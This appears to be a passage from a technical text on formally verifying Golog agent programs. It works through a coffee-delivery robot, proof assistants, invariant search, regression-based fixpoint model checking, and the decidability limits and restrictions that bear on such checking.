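selectRequest(sue)          nil       startGo(robotLocation, CM)
```

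The last instruction, startGo(CM, CM), is impossible, and the program has no alternative to it. Waiting doesn't help, because only endGo changes the robot's location and only the robot performs it.

Sue's request still counts as served, because the formula for "served" requires only that the request be selected. Fair is therefore false only if somebody else can ask, and the request axiom implies that somebody can. The axiom applies to every program, including one that selects Sue's request and then performs the test True? forever. The situation never changes after the selection, so the axiom can hold only if somebody may ask in that situation. DynaPoss depends on the situation, not the program, so the same person, say Joe, may also ask while DeliverCoffee is stuck. The queue has room for Joe's request, but the robot never selects it, so Fair is false in every model of the axioms.

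The missing test changes one line of the procedure:

```
Goto(l):   if robotLocation ≠ l
              then ( startGo(robotLocation, l); endGo(robotLocation, l) ) else True?
```

Starting the robot in Sue's office instead would be less reliable. The unique names axioms distinguish the coffee machine only from the offices of four named people, so a fifth person's office might be where the machine stands. The robot would then get stuck on the way to that office.

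With the repair, a proof of Fair can use a measure of three numbers: how many requests are ahead of Joe's, how many steps the robot needs to reach its next selection, and how many places in the queue are free. We compare these triples by the first number that differs. Selecting somebody else lowers the first number, any other step of the robot lowers the second, and a new request lowers the third. The triples cannot decrease forever, so Joe is eventually selected, provided that the robot always has a next step. That condition needs a separate proof by induction, which shows, for example, that the robot is at the machine with empty hands whenever pickupCoffee comes next. The proof would fail at this point with the printed version of Goto.

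The measure also exposes a second error, since it assumes that a request leaves the robot's program unchanged. De Giacomo and colleagues intend this, but they add the rule for requests to the clauses that define Trans for every program, including the parts of larger programs. It therefore also applies to the test ¬True? at the end of the loop. The part before that test is an iteration, which may always stop, so the rule for sequences yields

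```
(L, s)  →  (¬True?, do(requestCoffee(sue), s))
```

When the request arrives, the program leaves its loop and only a test that never succeeds remains. This can happen with the first request, so Fair stays false even after Goto is repaired. The definition must allow requests only as steps of the whole program. Running the environment as a second process, as in the smaller version of the example, ensures this.

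Neither error affects the fixpoint method, but they show that an unwritten proof is weak evidence, even for a dozen-line program written by experts. Anyone who had tried to prove Fair in a proof assistant would have got stuck on both errors. The type checker would also have rejected the queue axioms, which define dequeue with one argument but use it with two. However, a proof assistant would have accepted a definition of "served" that doesn't involve any coffee.

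### CASLve: proofs with a proof assistant

*The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems* (Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque, 2002) presents CASLve, an environment for such proofs. Its language, CASL, combines ConGolog with a logic of what agents know and want. CASLve encodes CASL in PVS, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. The user states a theorem and enters commands, and PVS checks each step and handles routine reasoning.

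Encoding the programs required care because CASLve represents πx.δ as a function from objects to programs. Such a function can return one action for the number 1, two actions for the number 2, and so on. A pick over all numbers then has no upper limit on its length, even though it contains no loop. Shapiro and colleagues exclude these cases by requiring all results of the function to have the same structure, and they prove that transitions from the remaining programs never lead outside that class.

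Their main example is a theorem that every program without while-loops or nondeterministic iteration terminates. The proof uses the length of the remaining program as its measure. An action or a test has length 1, a sequence or a concurrent pair has the sum of its parts, and a choice has the length of its longer branch. A loop over a fixed list has the length of its body times the length of the list. The key lemma states that every step makes the program shorter. After the user enters the induction command, PVS splits the lemma into one case per construct. For a test, the user then simplifies the goal and expands the definition of Trans, which shows that nothing remains after the test. Expanding the definition of length leaves 0 < 1, which one more command proves. The user therefore has to find the measure, choose the induction and decide which definitions to expand, while PVS carries out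 the resulting steps.

For an endless program, the theorem can show that a single round does not go on forever. It applies to ServeCoffee, which contains no loop. However, "terminates" here means only that no infinite execution exists, so the jammed ServeCoffee also terminates. A proof of liveness must also show that the robot can always continue.

Whole systems took more work to verify. Shapiro and colleagues specify a meeting scheduler in which organizers send requests to personal agents that manage people's diaries. The theorem covers the organizers but not the personal agents, which react to requests through interrupts and so have no bound on their length. The argument that the system still terminates is that personal agents act only in response to organizers and each response is finite, but in 2002 the formal proof was still future work. Shapiro's thesis, *Specifying and verifying multiagent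 systems using the cognitive agents specification language (CASL)*, adds a framework for compositional verification, which builds a proof about a program from proofs about its parts, and proves some properties of three multiagent systems. A later chapter in *Specification and Verification of Multi-agent Systems* (2010), edited by Dastani, Hindriks and Meyer, contains theorems about the agents' mental states, for example that an agent adopts a goal on request unless it already has the opposite goal.

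### Hoare triples and the search for invariants

For programs that do terminate, Liu developed a Hoare-style proof system. Its triples {P} δ {Q} mean that if P holds before δ, then Q holds after every complete execution of δ. The hard part of such a proof is nearly always finding the loop invariant, a condition that every iteration of the loop preserves. This takes insight when done by hand, but Mo, Li and Liu (2016) automate the search in *Automatic Verification of Golog Programs via Predicate Abstraction*.

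They build on a method by Li and Liu that carries Q backwards through the program and computes what must hold beforehand. For actions, tests and choices this is a mechanical rewriting. For a loop "while φ do δ", it needs a formula η that satisfies two conditions:

```
η ∧ φ     ⊃   η holds again after every execution of δ
η ∧ ¬φ    ⊃   Q
```

The search starts with η = Q ∨ φ, which automatically satisfies the second condition. If the first condition fails, the system strengthens η and tries again. Li and Liu used handcrafted heuristics for the strengthening. Mo and colleagues use predicate abstraction. They collect the predicates that occur in the program and the triple, and try combinations of them from short to long. A candidate must hold in the states that a few small test runs pass through, which eliminates most wrong guesses with little computation. Z3, an automatic theorem prover, then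 checks the remaining candidates for all cases. The result is "yes", "no" or "undetermined".

In their simplest example, a pointer moves from the right end of an array to the left and marks each cell as visited. The system finds the invariant that every cell to the right of the pointer is marked, which proves the result for arrays of any length. The six programs with arithmetic took the following times:

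| Program | Task | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1D | visit every cell of an array | 1 |
| Arith | raise a number to 2N in steps of two | 1 |
| Addition | compute A · B by adding one at a time | 2 |
| Sort | sort an array | 230 |
| Find | mark the nonzero entries of an array | 444 |
| PrizeA1 | visit every cell of a square grid | failed |

The system failed on PrizeA1 because the invariant needs two new clauses at once, and the search adds only one at a time. Searching for pairs would vastly increase the number of candidates. On eight domains without arithmetic, the system was often far slower than Li and Liu's heuristics. For Gripper, the average time rose from 3 seconds to 816. The system also needed people to supply the initial test states and the general constraints on each domain, whereas the older method found those constraints automatically.

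Some of these proofs cover less than the task suggests. The printed invariant for the inner loop of Addition simplifies to sum = 5i + j, where i and j count the rounds of the two loops, and this is correct only if B is 5. In the array example, the printed successor state axiom lets the pointer keep its old value after any action, including a move. After a move from 3 to 2, the pointer is therefore at both positions, a contradiction from which every theorem follows. This may be only a misprint, but anyone using an automatic prover should check that the axioms are consistent before trusting a proof it finds.

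Like the relation Do, Hoare triples describe only complete executions, so a program that has none satisfies every triple. Mo and colleagues ran into this problem when verifying strategies for games. In one game, two players take turns removing one to three stones, and whoever takes the last stone loses. A faulty strategy may leave a player facing a single stone with no rule for what to do. The program then blocks, and the triple for winning doesn't reveal the fault. They therefore verified a second triple, in which nondeterministic iteration replaces the while-loop and the postcondition is that some rule applies. For the correct strategy, the two proofs took 13 and 3 seconds.

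The same substitution makes the technique useful for endless programs. If δ is the body of an infinite loop, then {P} δ* {Q} means that Q holds at the start of every round, because δ* may stop after any number of rounds. Taking "the robot is not at the coffee machine" as Q would have exposed the error in Goto after zero rounds. Such a triple does not cover liveness, and it covers requests that arrive in the middle of a round only if the programmer writes them into δ.

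### Proofs written by AI

All this work has needed expert time above all, and AI has begun to reduce that need sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of task that used to take experts years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) had presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that proofs suit language models particularly well because a model's mistakes do no harm, since the proof checker rejects an invalid proof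 and the model tries again. Nobody appears to have published an AI-written proof about a Golog program yet, although the axioms of the coffee robot are tiny by comparison. The checker would guarantee only that the theorem follows from the axioms, so a person would still have to notice that "served" means "selected" or that a pointer is in two places at once.

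## Computing the answer by working backwards through the program

A proof by coinduction needs an invariant, and in the proofs above a person had to find it. Claßen and Lakemeyer's 2008 algorithm computes the invariant. It starts from the requirement and works out what must hold one action earlier, then two, and so on, until going back further changes nothing. A theorem prover then checks whether the initial database entails the resulting condition on the initial situation.

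The approach comes from symbolic model checking, which hardware engineers use for circuits with too many states to list. A formula represents the set of states in which it is true, and the algorithm transforms formulas instead of processing states individually. The formulas for circuits are propositional, but Claßen and Lakemeyer use first-order formulas, so a single formula can represent infinitely many states. For example, "exactly one person is waiting" covers one state for every person who might be waiting.

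### Regression

Going back over one action is a matter of rewriting. Suppose we want to know when the robot holds coffee after Sue has sent a request:

```
[requestCoffee(sue)] HoldingCoffee

≡     requestCoffee(sue) = pickupCoffee
   ∨ (HoldingCoffee ∧ ¬∃p. requestCoffee(sue) = bringCoffee(p))

≡     ⊥ ∨ (HoldingCoffee ∧ ¬⊥)

≡     HoldingCoffee
```

The first step replaces the left side of the successor state axiom with its right side, substituting Sue's request for the variable a. The second step uses the unique names axioms, which imply that a request is neither a pickup nor a delivery. So the robot holds coffee after the request if and only if it held coffee before.

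This rewriting is called regression, and R[α] denotes the result of applying it to α. Regression also replaces [t]Occ(t′) with t = t′, and Poss(t) and Exo(t) with the right sides of their axioms. If α contains several actions in a row, regression removes them one at a time until only a condition on the initial situation remains. By the regression theorem, the whole theory entails α exactly when the initial database entails R[α].

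For the queue with two places, let One(queue) mean that exactly one person is waiting. For possible actions, regression gives these results:

```
condition afterwards    action               condition before
Empty(queue)            requestCoffee(p)     ⊥
One(queue)              requestCoffee(p)     Empty(queue)
Full(queue)             requestCoffee(p)     One(queue)
Empty(queue)            selectRequest(p)     One(queue), with p at the front
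One(queue)              selectRequest(p)     Full(queue), with p at the front
Full(queue)             selectRequest(p)     ⊥
```

The other three actions leave all these conditions unchanged.

### The characteristic graph

Regression alone can deal only with a given finite sequence of actions, while an endless program has infinitely many sequences of unlimited length. But the program that remains to be executed takes only a few forms, and the characteristic graph has one node for each. The coffee robot and its environment have three:

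```
v0    δcoffee ‖ δexo
v1    (pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(p); δcoffee) ‖ δexo
v2    (bringCoffee(p); δcoffee) ‖ δexo

from    to       action                    condition
v0      v0       wait                      Empty(queue)
v0      v1       πp: selectRequest(p)      ¬Empty(queue) ∧ IsFirst(queue, p)
v1      v2       pickupCoffee              ¬HoldingCoffee
v2      v0       bringCoffee(p)            HoldingCoffee
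each    itself   πp: requestCoffee(p)      ¬Full(queue)
```

The conditions combine the program's tests with the actions' preconditions. Each node also has a condition under which the program may stop there, which for this program is always ⊥. The algorithm accepts only programs that consist of one or more infinite loops running in parallel, so no run can terminate.

The variable p stays free at v1 and v2 because the robot chose its value on the way there. This lets the graph represent the chosen customer without a separate node for each one. Suppose we want the next delivery to go to Sue. Working backwards through the delivery, from v0 to v2, turns Occ(bringCoffee(sue)) into p = sue, and going back to v1 leaves this unchanged. The edge from v0 to v1 then binds p, and ∃p. IsFirst(queue, p) ∧ p = sue simplifies to IsFirst(queue, sue), so Sue has to be at the front of the queue at v0.

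The algorithm builds the program's graph from the graphs of its parts. An action gives two nodes and an edge between them. For a sequence, every node where the first part may stop also gets the edges that leave the second graph's start node. For two concurrent parts, the nodes are all pairs made of one node from each graph. The robot's graph has three nodes and the environment's has one, so the combined graph has three. With four such robots and one environment, it would have 81.

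### Labels and the three procedures

A label pairs a node with a formula and represents all configurations that have the node's remaining program and satisfy the formula. The 2008 version allows several labels per node, at least one of which must hold. Claßen and colleagues combine their formulas into a single disjunction, so a labelling L assigns one formula L(v) to each node v. This is easier to follow and gives the same result.

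The pre-image of a labelling describes the configurations from which one step can lead into it:

```
PRE[L](v)  =  the disjunction, over all edges from v to some v′ with
              variables x, action t and condition φ, of
              R[ ∃x. φ ∧ [t] L(v′) ]
```

So PRE does for labels what the operator ⟨−⟩ does in the mu-calculus. The three procedures all build on it. In the following version, ∧ and ∨ combine the labels node by node:

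```
CHECKEX[δ, φ]                        some run satisfies Xφ
   L := PRE[φ at every node]
   return L(v0)

CHECKEU[δ, φ, ψ]                     some run satisfies φ U ψ
   L := ψ at every node
   repeat
      L′ := L
      L  := L′ ∨ (φ ∧ PRE[L′])
   until L ≡ L′
   return L(v0)

CHECKEG[δ, φ]                        some run satisfies Gφ
   L := φ at every node
   repeat
      L′ := L
      L  := L′ ∧ PRE[L′]
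   until L ≡ L′
   return L(v0)
```

"Next" requires only one step back. "Until" is the least fixpoint μZ. ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨−⟩Z), which CHECKEU approaches from below. Its labels first cover the configurations where ψ holds, and after n rounds they cover those that can reach ψ within n steps, with φ true along the way. "Always" is the greatest fixpoint νZ. φ ∧ ⟨−⟩Z, which CHECKEG approaches from above. It starts with every configuration where φ holds, and after n rounds it keeps only those from which φ can stay true for n more steps.

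The algorithm checks that a property holds on all runs by checking that no run violates it. For example, δGφ is equivalent to ¬⟨⟨δ⟩⟩(⊤ U ¬φ), so the algorithm checks this safety property by searching backwards from violations of φ. If a formula contains several program operators, the algorithm works from the inside out, replacing each operator with the formula returned by the procedure for that operator.

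A variant for terminating programs also accounts for where the program may stop. Claßen and Lakemeyer apply it to the program (πp. requestCoffee(p))*, which sends any finite number of requests, and ask whether the queue can be full afterwards. The graph has one node, and its label grows from Full to Full ∨ One and then to Full ∨ One ∨ Empty. Going back another step adds nothing, because the queue is never empty after a request. A full queue is therefore possible whatever the queue initially contains.

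### Can the robot go on forever without selecting a request?

This is the idling property, ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩Gψ with ψ = ¬∃p. Occ(selectRequest(p)). CHECKEG first labels all three nodes with ψ and then computes the pre-image. Three edges leave v0:

```
request   ∃p. ¬Full(queue) ∧ [requestCoffee(p)]ψ                          →  ¬Full(queue)
wait      Empty(queue) ∧ [wait]ψ                                          →  Empty(queue)
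select    ∃p. ¬Empty(queue) ∧ IsFirst(queue, p) ∧ [selectRequest(p)]ψ     →  ⊥
```

After a request or a wait, the last action was not a selection, so ψ holds and each of these edges contributes only its condition. After a selection, ψ is false, so the selection edge contributes nothing. An empty queue is not full, so the disjunction of the three results simplifies to ¬Full(queue). The new label of v0 is ψ ∧ ¬Full(queue), which means the robot can avoid a selection for at least one more step unless the queue is full.

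The remaining rounds follow the same pattern. Every label also contains ψ, which the table leaves out, and H stands for HoldingCoffee:

| Round | v0 | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| 1 | ¬Full | ¬Full ∨ ¬H | ¬Full ∨ H |
| 2 | Empty | Empty ∨ ¬H | Empty ∨ (One ∧ H) |
| 3 | Empty | ¬Full ∧ ¬H | Empty ∧ H |
| 4 | Empty | Empty ∧ ¬H | Empty ∧ H |
| 5 | Empty | Empty ∧ ¬H | Empty ∧ H |

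The second round, for instance, removes from v0's label the case in which one person is waiting. The only step from there that avoids a selection is another request, which fills the queue, and the first round already ruled out a full queue at v0. The fifth round changes nothing, and CHECKEG returns the label of v0, ψ ∧ Empty(queue). The robot can therefore idle forever, because ψ is true at the start, when no action has occurred, and the initial database contains Empty(queue).

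The final labels are an invariant in the sense of the previous section, because they describe a set of configurations that all satisfy ψ, and the fifth round shows that each of them has a successor in the set. The rounds delete the same cases in the same order as the earlier check on nine states, but that check needed a bisimulation to justify counting people, while here the counting results from the regression.

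The procedure uses the initial database only for the last test, so the programmer can use the same result with a weaker database. For example, ¬Full(queue) leaves the idling property undetermined, and the programmer can see from the result which fact is missing, namely that nobody is waiting at the start.

### Why three queue states are enough

The queue has infinitely many possible contents, but the labels distinguish only three cases:

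```
Empty    queue = list(e, e)
One      ∃x1. x1 ≠ e ∧ queue = list(x1, e)
Full     ∃x1 ∃x2. x1 ≠ e ∧ x2 ≠ e ∧ queue = list(x1, x2)
```

The existential quantifiers leave open who is waiting. No condition in the graph depends on a particular name, and regression turns these three formulas only into one another or into ⊥, so no new distinctions arise. Combining the three formulas with HoldingCoffee being true or false gives six cases for each of the three nodes, or eighteen in total. Each round of CHECKEG either removes at least one case or is the last, so this computation had to stop within nineteen rounds.

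The advantage over a fixed list of people grows with the length of the queue. With fifty employees and ten places, the queue has about 10¹⁷ possible contents, but the first-order method needs only eleven conditions, one for each possible number of people in the queue. Claßen and Lakemeyer used first-order logic despite its drawbacks because they expected many practical programs to behave like this one.

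### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Let C[φ] be the formula that the algorithm returns for a requirement φ. Claßen and Lakemeyer prove that if the computation of C[φ] terminates, then the whole theory entails φ exactly when the initial database and the unique names axioms entail C[φ]. Their theorem does not guarantee termination.

It also fails for programs that can jam. CHECKEX and CHECKEU look for a finite path to the desired situation without checking that the run can continue from there, although the 2008 definition does not count a jammed sequence as a run. Suppose the initial database leaves open whether the robot already holds a cup, and we ask whether some run ever contains a selection. CHECKEU returns a condition that is always true, because someone can make a request and the robot can then select it. But a robot that starts with a cup jams after its first selection, so none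 of its runs contains a selection, and the correct condition at the start is ¬HoldingCoffee. The fix is to first compute the final labels of CHECKEG[δ, ⊤], which describe the configurations from which a run can continue forever, and add them as a conjunct to CHECKEU's starting labels. CHECKEU then returns the correct condition.

The proof relies on the regression theorem, which assumes that the axioms give the queue exactly one value after every action. But the printed axioms give it no value after an impossible selection, such as selecting Joe when nobody is waiting, so no world satisfies them if different lists are different objects. Adding the condition that impossible actions leave the queue unchanged fixes this. The run above is not affected, because PRE never goes back over an impossible action.

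Another gap is that the 2008 precondition allows e, the marker for an empty place, to request coffee, because e is a name like any other. Such a request never fills a place, so the environment could repeat it forever while Sue waits, and CHECKEG would return ¬Full(queue) instead of Empty(queue). *Symbolic Verification of GOLOG Programs with First-Order BDDs* (Claßen, 2018) closes this gap with a precondition that excludes e.

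### Two reasons why the computation may not stop

The first reason is the test L ≡ L′, which checks whether two first-order formulas are equivalent. No algorithm can decide this for all formulas. For the coffee robot, simple rewriting is enough, such as replacing φ ∧ φ with φ, but in general a theorem prover may search forever. Regression makes this harder because it replaces short formulas with longer ones, and Claßen reports that their size tends to grow exponentially. Claßen's *Vergo*, a verification system for Golog programs, serves as a testbed for such algorithms.

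In theory, the verifier can avoid part of this problem, because a complete prover eventually finds a proof if two first-order formulas are equivalent. The verifier could start a proof attempt for each round and compute the next round in the meantime. If the labels stop changing, one of the attempts eventually succeeds. In the final test, however, the prover may still search forever if the initial database does not entail the result.

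The second reason is that the labels may never stop changing, in which case even a perfect equivalence test would not help. Kelly (2008), in *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reasoning in the Situation Calculus*, gives a small example with one fluent F and one action, which makes F(x) false whenever F is false of the successor of x. We can picture an endless row of lamps and an action that switches off every lamp whose right-hand neighbour is off. The program repeats this action forever, and we ask whether lamp 0 can stay lit:

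```
round 0    Lit(0)
round 1    Lit(0) ∧ Lit(1)
round 2    Lit(0) ∧ Lit(1) ∧ Lit(2)
round n    Lit(0) ∧ Lit(1) ∧ … ∧ Lit(n)
```

Any prover can quickly verify that each formula is strictly stronger than the one before. The correct condition is that every lamp in the row is lit, but no round produces it. With a row of a hundred lamps, the computation would stop after about a hundred rounds.

The same problem arises if we ask whether a coffee robot with an unlimited queue can ever empty the queue. The robot needs three actions for each person, so every third round of CHECKEU extends the label of v0 to queues with one more person. The robot can empty any finite queue, but each round covers only queues up to a certain length.

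The verifier can sometimes answer the question before the labels converge. The labels of CHECKEU only grow, so if the program cannot jam and the initial database entails the label of v0 after some round, the desired run exists and the verifier can stop. The labels of CHECKEG only shrink, so if the database contradicts the label of v0 after some round, no suitable run exists. For example, if we know that lamp 3 is off, the third round shows that lamp 0 cannot stay lit. For a safety property, the run that CHECKEU looks for is a violation. The verifier can therefore find an error before the labels converge, but it can prove the program correct only if they do converge. Certain restrictions on the action theory and the program guarantee convergence.

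### Arbitrary temporal formulas

The 2008 algorithm requires every temporal operator to come directly after a program operator. The idling property has this form, but the service property does not, because its F has no program operator of its own and adding one would restart the program at every request. The algorithm therefore could not check the service property, one of the two that Claßen and Lakemeyer used to introduce their example.

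In 2010 the same two researchers extended the method to arbitrary temporal formulas. Their algorithm is modelled on the classical procedure for CTL*, which also works from the inside out but can handle several temporal operators under one quantifier over runs. It does this by tracking what a run still has to fulfil at each point, for instance that a certain selection must still occur. Propositional logic allows only finitely many such obligations. With quantifiers, each customer may create a new obligation, and the extension adds techniques for dealing with this.

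The service property needs less than the full extension. CHECKEG computes a label for every node but returns only the label of v0. If we also keep the other labels, we know for each remaining program when a run can continue in the required way, and nothing has to restart. For any customer c, we look for a violation, which is a run on which c asks and the robot never selects c afterwards.

First we compute the greatest fixpoint for "the robot never selects c from now on". Seven rounds change the labels and the eighth does not. This agrees with the earlier bound, by which a queue of two delays a selection by at most seven actions. Apart from the condition that the last action was not a selection of c, the labels are

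```
v0    c is not in the queue  ∧  (¬HoldingCoffee ∨ Empty(queue))
v1    c is not in the queue  ∧  ¬HoldingCoffee
v2    c is not in the queue  ∧  HoldingCoffee
```

The conditions on HoldingCoffee exclude configurations in which the robot would jam. We then add Occ(requestCoffee(c)) to each label and search backwards with the loop of CHECKEU. Only request edges can make Occ(requestCoffee(c)) true, and a request by c puts c in the queue, which contradicts the labels. All pre-images are therefore ⊥. The condition left at v0 requires that c has just made a request, which is false at the start because no action has occurred yet. No violation exists, so the service property holds. Because c is a variable, this single computation covers every customer.

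In the same year, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce applied fixpoint computations on characteristic graphs to games between several agents, as Claßen and colleagues note.

### Persistence as a special case

Kelly and Pearce, in *Property Persistence in the Situation Calculus*, study a simpler question, in which no program restricts the order of actions. Given a condition φ and a description α of certain actions, they ask when φ holds now and continues to hold however many actions of this kind occur. A direct proof needs the second-order induction axiom for situations, which makes automation difficult. Their algorithm uses only first-order reasoning:

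```
P := φ
repeat
   P′ := P
   P  := P′ ∧ R[ ∀a. (α(a) ⊃ [a]P′) ]
until P′ ⊃ P
return P′
```

This approaches the greatest fixpoint νZ. φ ∧ [−]Z from above. The final test has to check only one implication, because P always implies P′. The same shortcut works for CHECKEG because its labels also only become stronger.

When the actions are requests for coffee and φ is ¬Full(queue), P is Empty(queue) after one round, since a single request must not fill the queue. After two rounds P is ⊥. So there is no situation in which the queue is sure to keep a free place if only the environment acts, and the robot has to free one.

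Claßen and Lakemeyer point out that their method covers persistence as a special case. The corresponding program repeatedly picks any action that satisfies α and performs it, and its graph has a single node. The condition φ persists exactly when no sequence of such actions leads to ¬φ, which CHECKEU can check. Here the procedure is correct as printed, because persistence concerns every situation that these actions can reach, including those where no further such action is possible.

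The narrower question is practical because its answer is an ordinary condition on the current situation, which an agent can compute once, store and evaluate again after every action. Among the uses Kelly lists, an agent can check before each step whether the step would put its goal permanently out of reach, and can find out whether its own actions could ever achieve the goal or whether it needs help from another agent. Kelly's main application is to agents that do not observe every action. Such an agent can be sure of a condition only if the condition persists under all the actions the agent may have missed.

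## Why no algorithm settles every case, and which restrictions help

The fixpoint computation can run forever. No algorithm can avoid this entirely, because Golog programs can simulate Turing machines, and no algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it halts. Claßen and colleagues identify three restrictions on theories and programs that together guarantee an answer: one on the logic, one on the effects of actions and one on the pick operator. They also show that dropping any one restriction makes the problem undecidable again.

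### A Turing machine as a Golog program

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has finitely many states, a tape of cells that starts on the left and continues forever to the right, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. Its rules have the form "in state A on a blank cell, write 1, move right and go to state B". The machine halts when it reaches state H. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts.

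To simulate a machine in Golog, we let objects stand for the cells and describe the rest with fluents:

```
Pos(x)            the head is at cell x
State_A           the machine is in state A        (one fluent per state)
Symbol_1(x)       cell x contains a 1              (one fluent per symbol)
Visited(x)        the head has been at x
Next(x, y)        y is the cell directly to the right of x
```

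At the start, the head is at the cell c0, which is the only visited cell. The machine is in state A, every cell is blank, and Next holds of no cells at all. The rule above becomes an action r1(x, y), where x is the cell that the head leaves and y the cell that it enters:

```
r1(x, y)    makes true     Pos(y), Visited(y), Next(x, y), Symbol_1(x), State_B
            makes false    Pos(x), Symbol_blank(x), State_A
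```

A small piece of program decides when this action may occur and with which cells:

```
ρ1  =  πx. πy. ( State_A ∧ Pos(x) ∧ Symbol_blank(x)
                 ∧ ( Next(x, y) ∨ (¬∃y.Next(x, y) ∧ ¬Visited(y)) )? ;
                 r1(x, y) )
```

The test forces x to be the current cell. If that cell already has a right neighbour, y must be that neighbour. Otherwise y can be any object that the head has never visited, and the action makes it the right neighbour. Such objects never run out, because the logic has infinitely many names. A rule that moves left requires Next(y, x) instead.

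The whole program repeats one rule after another:

```
δT  =  loop:  ρ1 | ρ2 | … | ρn | (State_H? ; rest)
```

The action rest changes nothing. It keeps the program running after the machine halts, because only infinite sequences count as runs of a non-terminating program.

Suppose the machine has two more rules. In state B on a blank cell it writes 1, moves left and goes to A. In state A on a 1 it leaves the 1 alone, moves right and goes to H. The program then runs as follows, where n is any object other than c0:

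| Action | State | Head | Cells with a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | c0 | none |
| r1(c0, n) | B | n | c0 |
| r2(n, c0) | A | c0 | c0, n |
| r3(c0, n) | H | n | c0, n |
| rest, rest, … | H | n | c0, n |

In the third step the program can no longer choose a fresh object, because Next(c0, n) already holds.

Every run of δT goes through the same states as the machine, and runs differ only in the objects they use as cells. The formula δT F State_H is therefore valid if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm can construct the theory and the program from the machine's rules. A verifier that always gave the right answer would solve the halting problem, so no such verifier exists.

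The initial database in this construction fully specifies the starting state, so the difficulty doesn't come from missing facts about it.

If the machine halts, a backward search such as CHECKEU finds the run to State_H after finitely many rounds, but if it never halts, the search may run forever. No additional method could confirm every case in which State_H is never reached, because running it alongside the search would decide the halting problem. For these programs, a verifier can therefore find every violation of "the machine never reaches H", given enough time, but it cannot confirm the property in every case where it holds. When the initial database leaves facts open, the verifier may miss violations too. A violation then exists if even one model of the axioms allows it, and no algorithm can confirm that a first-order theory has a model in every case where it does.

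### Two variables

The first step is to make the equivalence test decidable. Claßen and colleagues write all conditions in ES2, a fragment with only two variables for objects, x and y. The only other terms for objects are constants, and fluents and actions have at most two arguments. Regression removes the actions and leaves a formula of FO2, first-order logic with two variables. Mortimer proved in 1975 that an algorithm can decide whether such a formula has a model. Equivalence is therefore decidable too, because two formulas are equivalent if no model makes one true and the other false.

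Two variables go further than it may seem, because a formula can use them again. This one means that three moves through doors are possible from room x:

```
∃y ( Door(x, y) ∧ ∃x ( Door(y, x) ∧ ∃y Door(x, y) ) )
```

Paths of any fixed length work in the same way. But no formula with two variables can require a relation to be transitive, since "if x leads to y and y leads to z, then x leads to z" needs a third variable. FO2 also cannot limit each robot to one charging station. The larger fragment C2 adds quantifiers such as "at most one", which make this possible, and is still decidable. Claßen and colleagues note that their convergence results don't depend on the choice of logic, so C2 can replace FO2.

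Regression must not introduce a third variable either, but the successor state axioms it uses have their own variables, which may clash with those already in the formula. Claßen and colleagues use a variant of regression by Gu and Soutchanski that swaps or reuses x and y where necessary. This variant requires every action in the formula to be ground.

### Context-free and local effects

Even if the equivalence tests are decidable, the labels may keep changing forever. Ensuring that they stop also requires restricting the effects of actions, and either of two restrictions is enough.

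In a context-free theory, the effect of an action never depends on a fluent. It may depend on rigid predicates, whose truth no action changes. In a local-effect theory, an action may have effects that depend on fluents, but it changes only facts about objects named in its arguments. Three axioms based on those of Claßen and colleagues show the difference:

```
[a] Broken(x)  ≡   (a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x))
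                 ∨ (Broken(x) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))

[a] Locked(x)  ≡   ∃y (HaveKey(y) ∧ a = lock(x, y))
                 ∨ (Locked(x) ∧ ∀y (a = unlock(x, y) ⊃ ¬HaveKey(y)))

[a] Dead(x)    ≡   ∃y (a = explode(y) ∧ Close(x, y))  ∨  Dead(x)
```

| Axiom | Context-free | Local-effect |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | yes, if Fragile is rigid | yes, drop(x) names the object that breaks |
| Locked | no, the robot can gain or lose a key | yes, lock(x, y) names the door |
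| Dead | no, people can move closer or away | no, explode(y) names the bomb but no victims |

If nobody ever moved, Close would be rigid and the bomb axiom would be context-free, but still not local-effect. So neither the context-free class nor the local-effect class contains the other. Both include the operators of STRIPS, a classical planning language in which an action adds some facts and deletes others.

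Facts that replace one another are easy to misjudge. Claßen and colleagues count their axiom for painting as local-effect, but painting a blue door red also deletes the fact that the door is blue, and paint(door, red) does not name the old colour. The same happens when goTo(kitchen) deletes the robot's previous location. An extra argument solves the problem. In a blocks world by Zarrieß and Claßen (2014), in *On the Decidability of Verifying LTL Properties of Golog Programs*, the action move(x, y, z) takes block x from y to z. For move(c1, c2, c3) this gives four effects:

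```
On(c1, c3)    ¬On(c1, c2)    Clear(c2)    ¬Clear(c3)
```

Each effect concerns only c1, c2 and c3. The three arguments cause no trouble for the logic, since a ground action contains no variables.

The convergence theorems cover theories whose axioms are all context-free and theories whose axioms are all local-effect. They don't cover a theory that combines goTo(kitchen) with the lock axiom, even though each of its axioms belongs to one class or the other. Replacing goTo(l) with go(l1, l2) makes the whole theory local-effect.

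Some domains don't allow such a rewriting. An explosion, for example, may affect any number of people, so no fixed list of arguments can name them all. For these domains, *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* describes wider classes of theories that restrict how the fluents depend on one another.

### Picks over a finite list

The remaining restriction limits each pick to a list of constants. It then becomes an abbreviation for a choice between finitely many programs:

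```
πx:{c1, …, ck}. δ    =    δ[c1] | … | δ[ck]
```

Here δ[c] is δ with c in place of x. As a result, the program contains only finitely many actions, all of them ground. The same restriction has to apply to the environment, so only people on the list can send requests.

The result is still not an ordinary finite-state system, because quantifiers in tests, effects and requirements range over infinitely many objects. The program cannot name most of these objects, and the initial database may not specify what is true of them.

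The coffee robot breaks all three restrictions. Its queue is a fluent whose value is a list, the effect of a selection depends on who is waiting, and its picks range over everybody. Its labels still converged, so although the restrictions guarantee convergence, a program may not need them.

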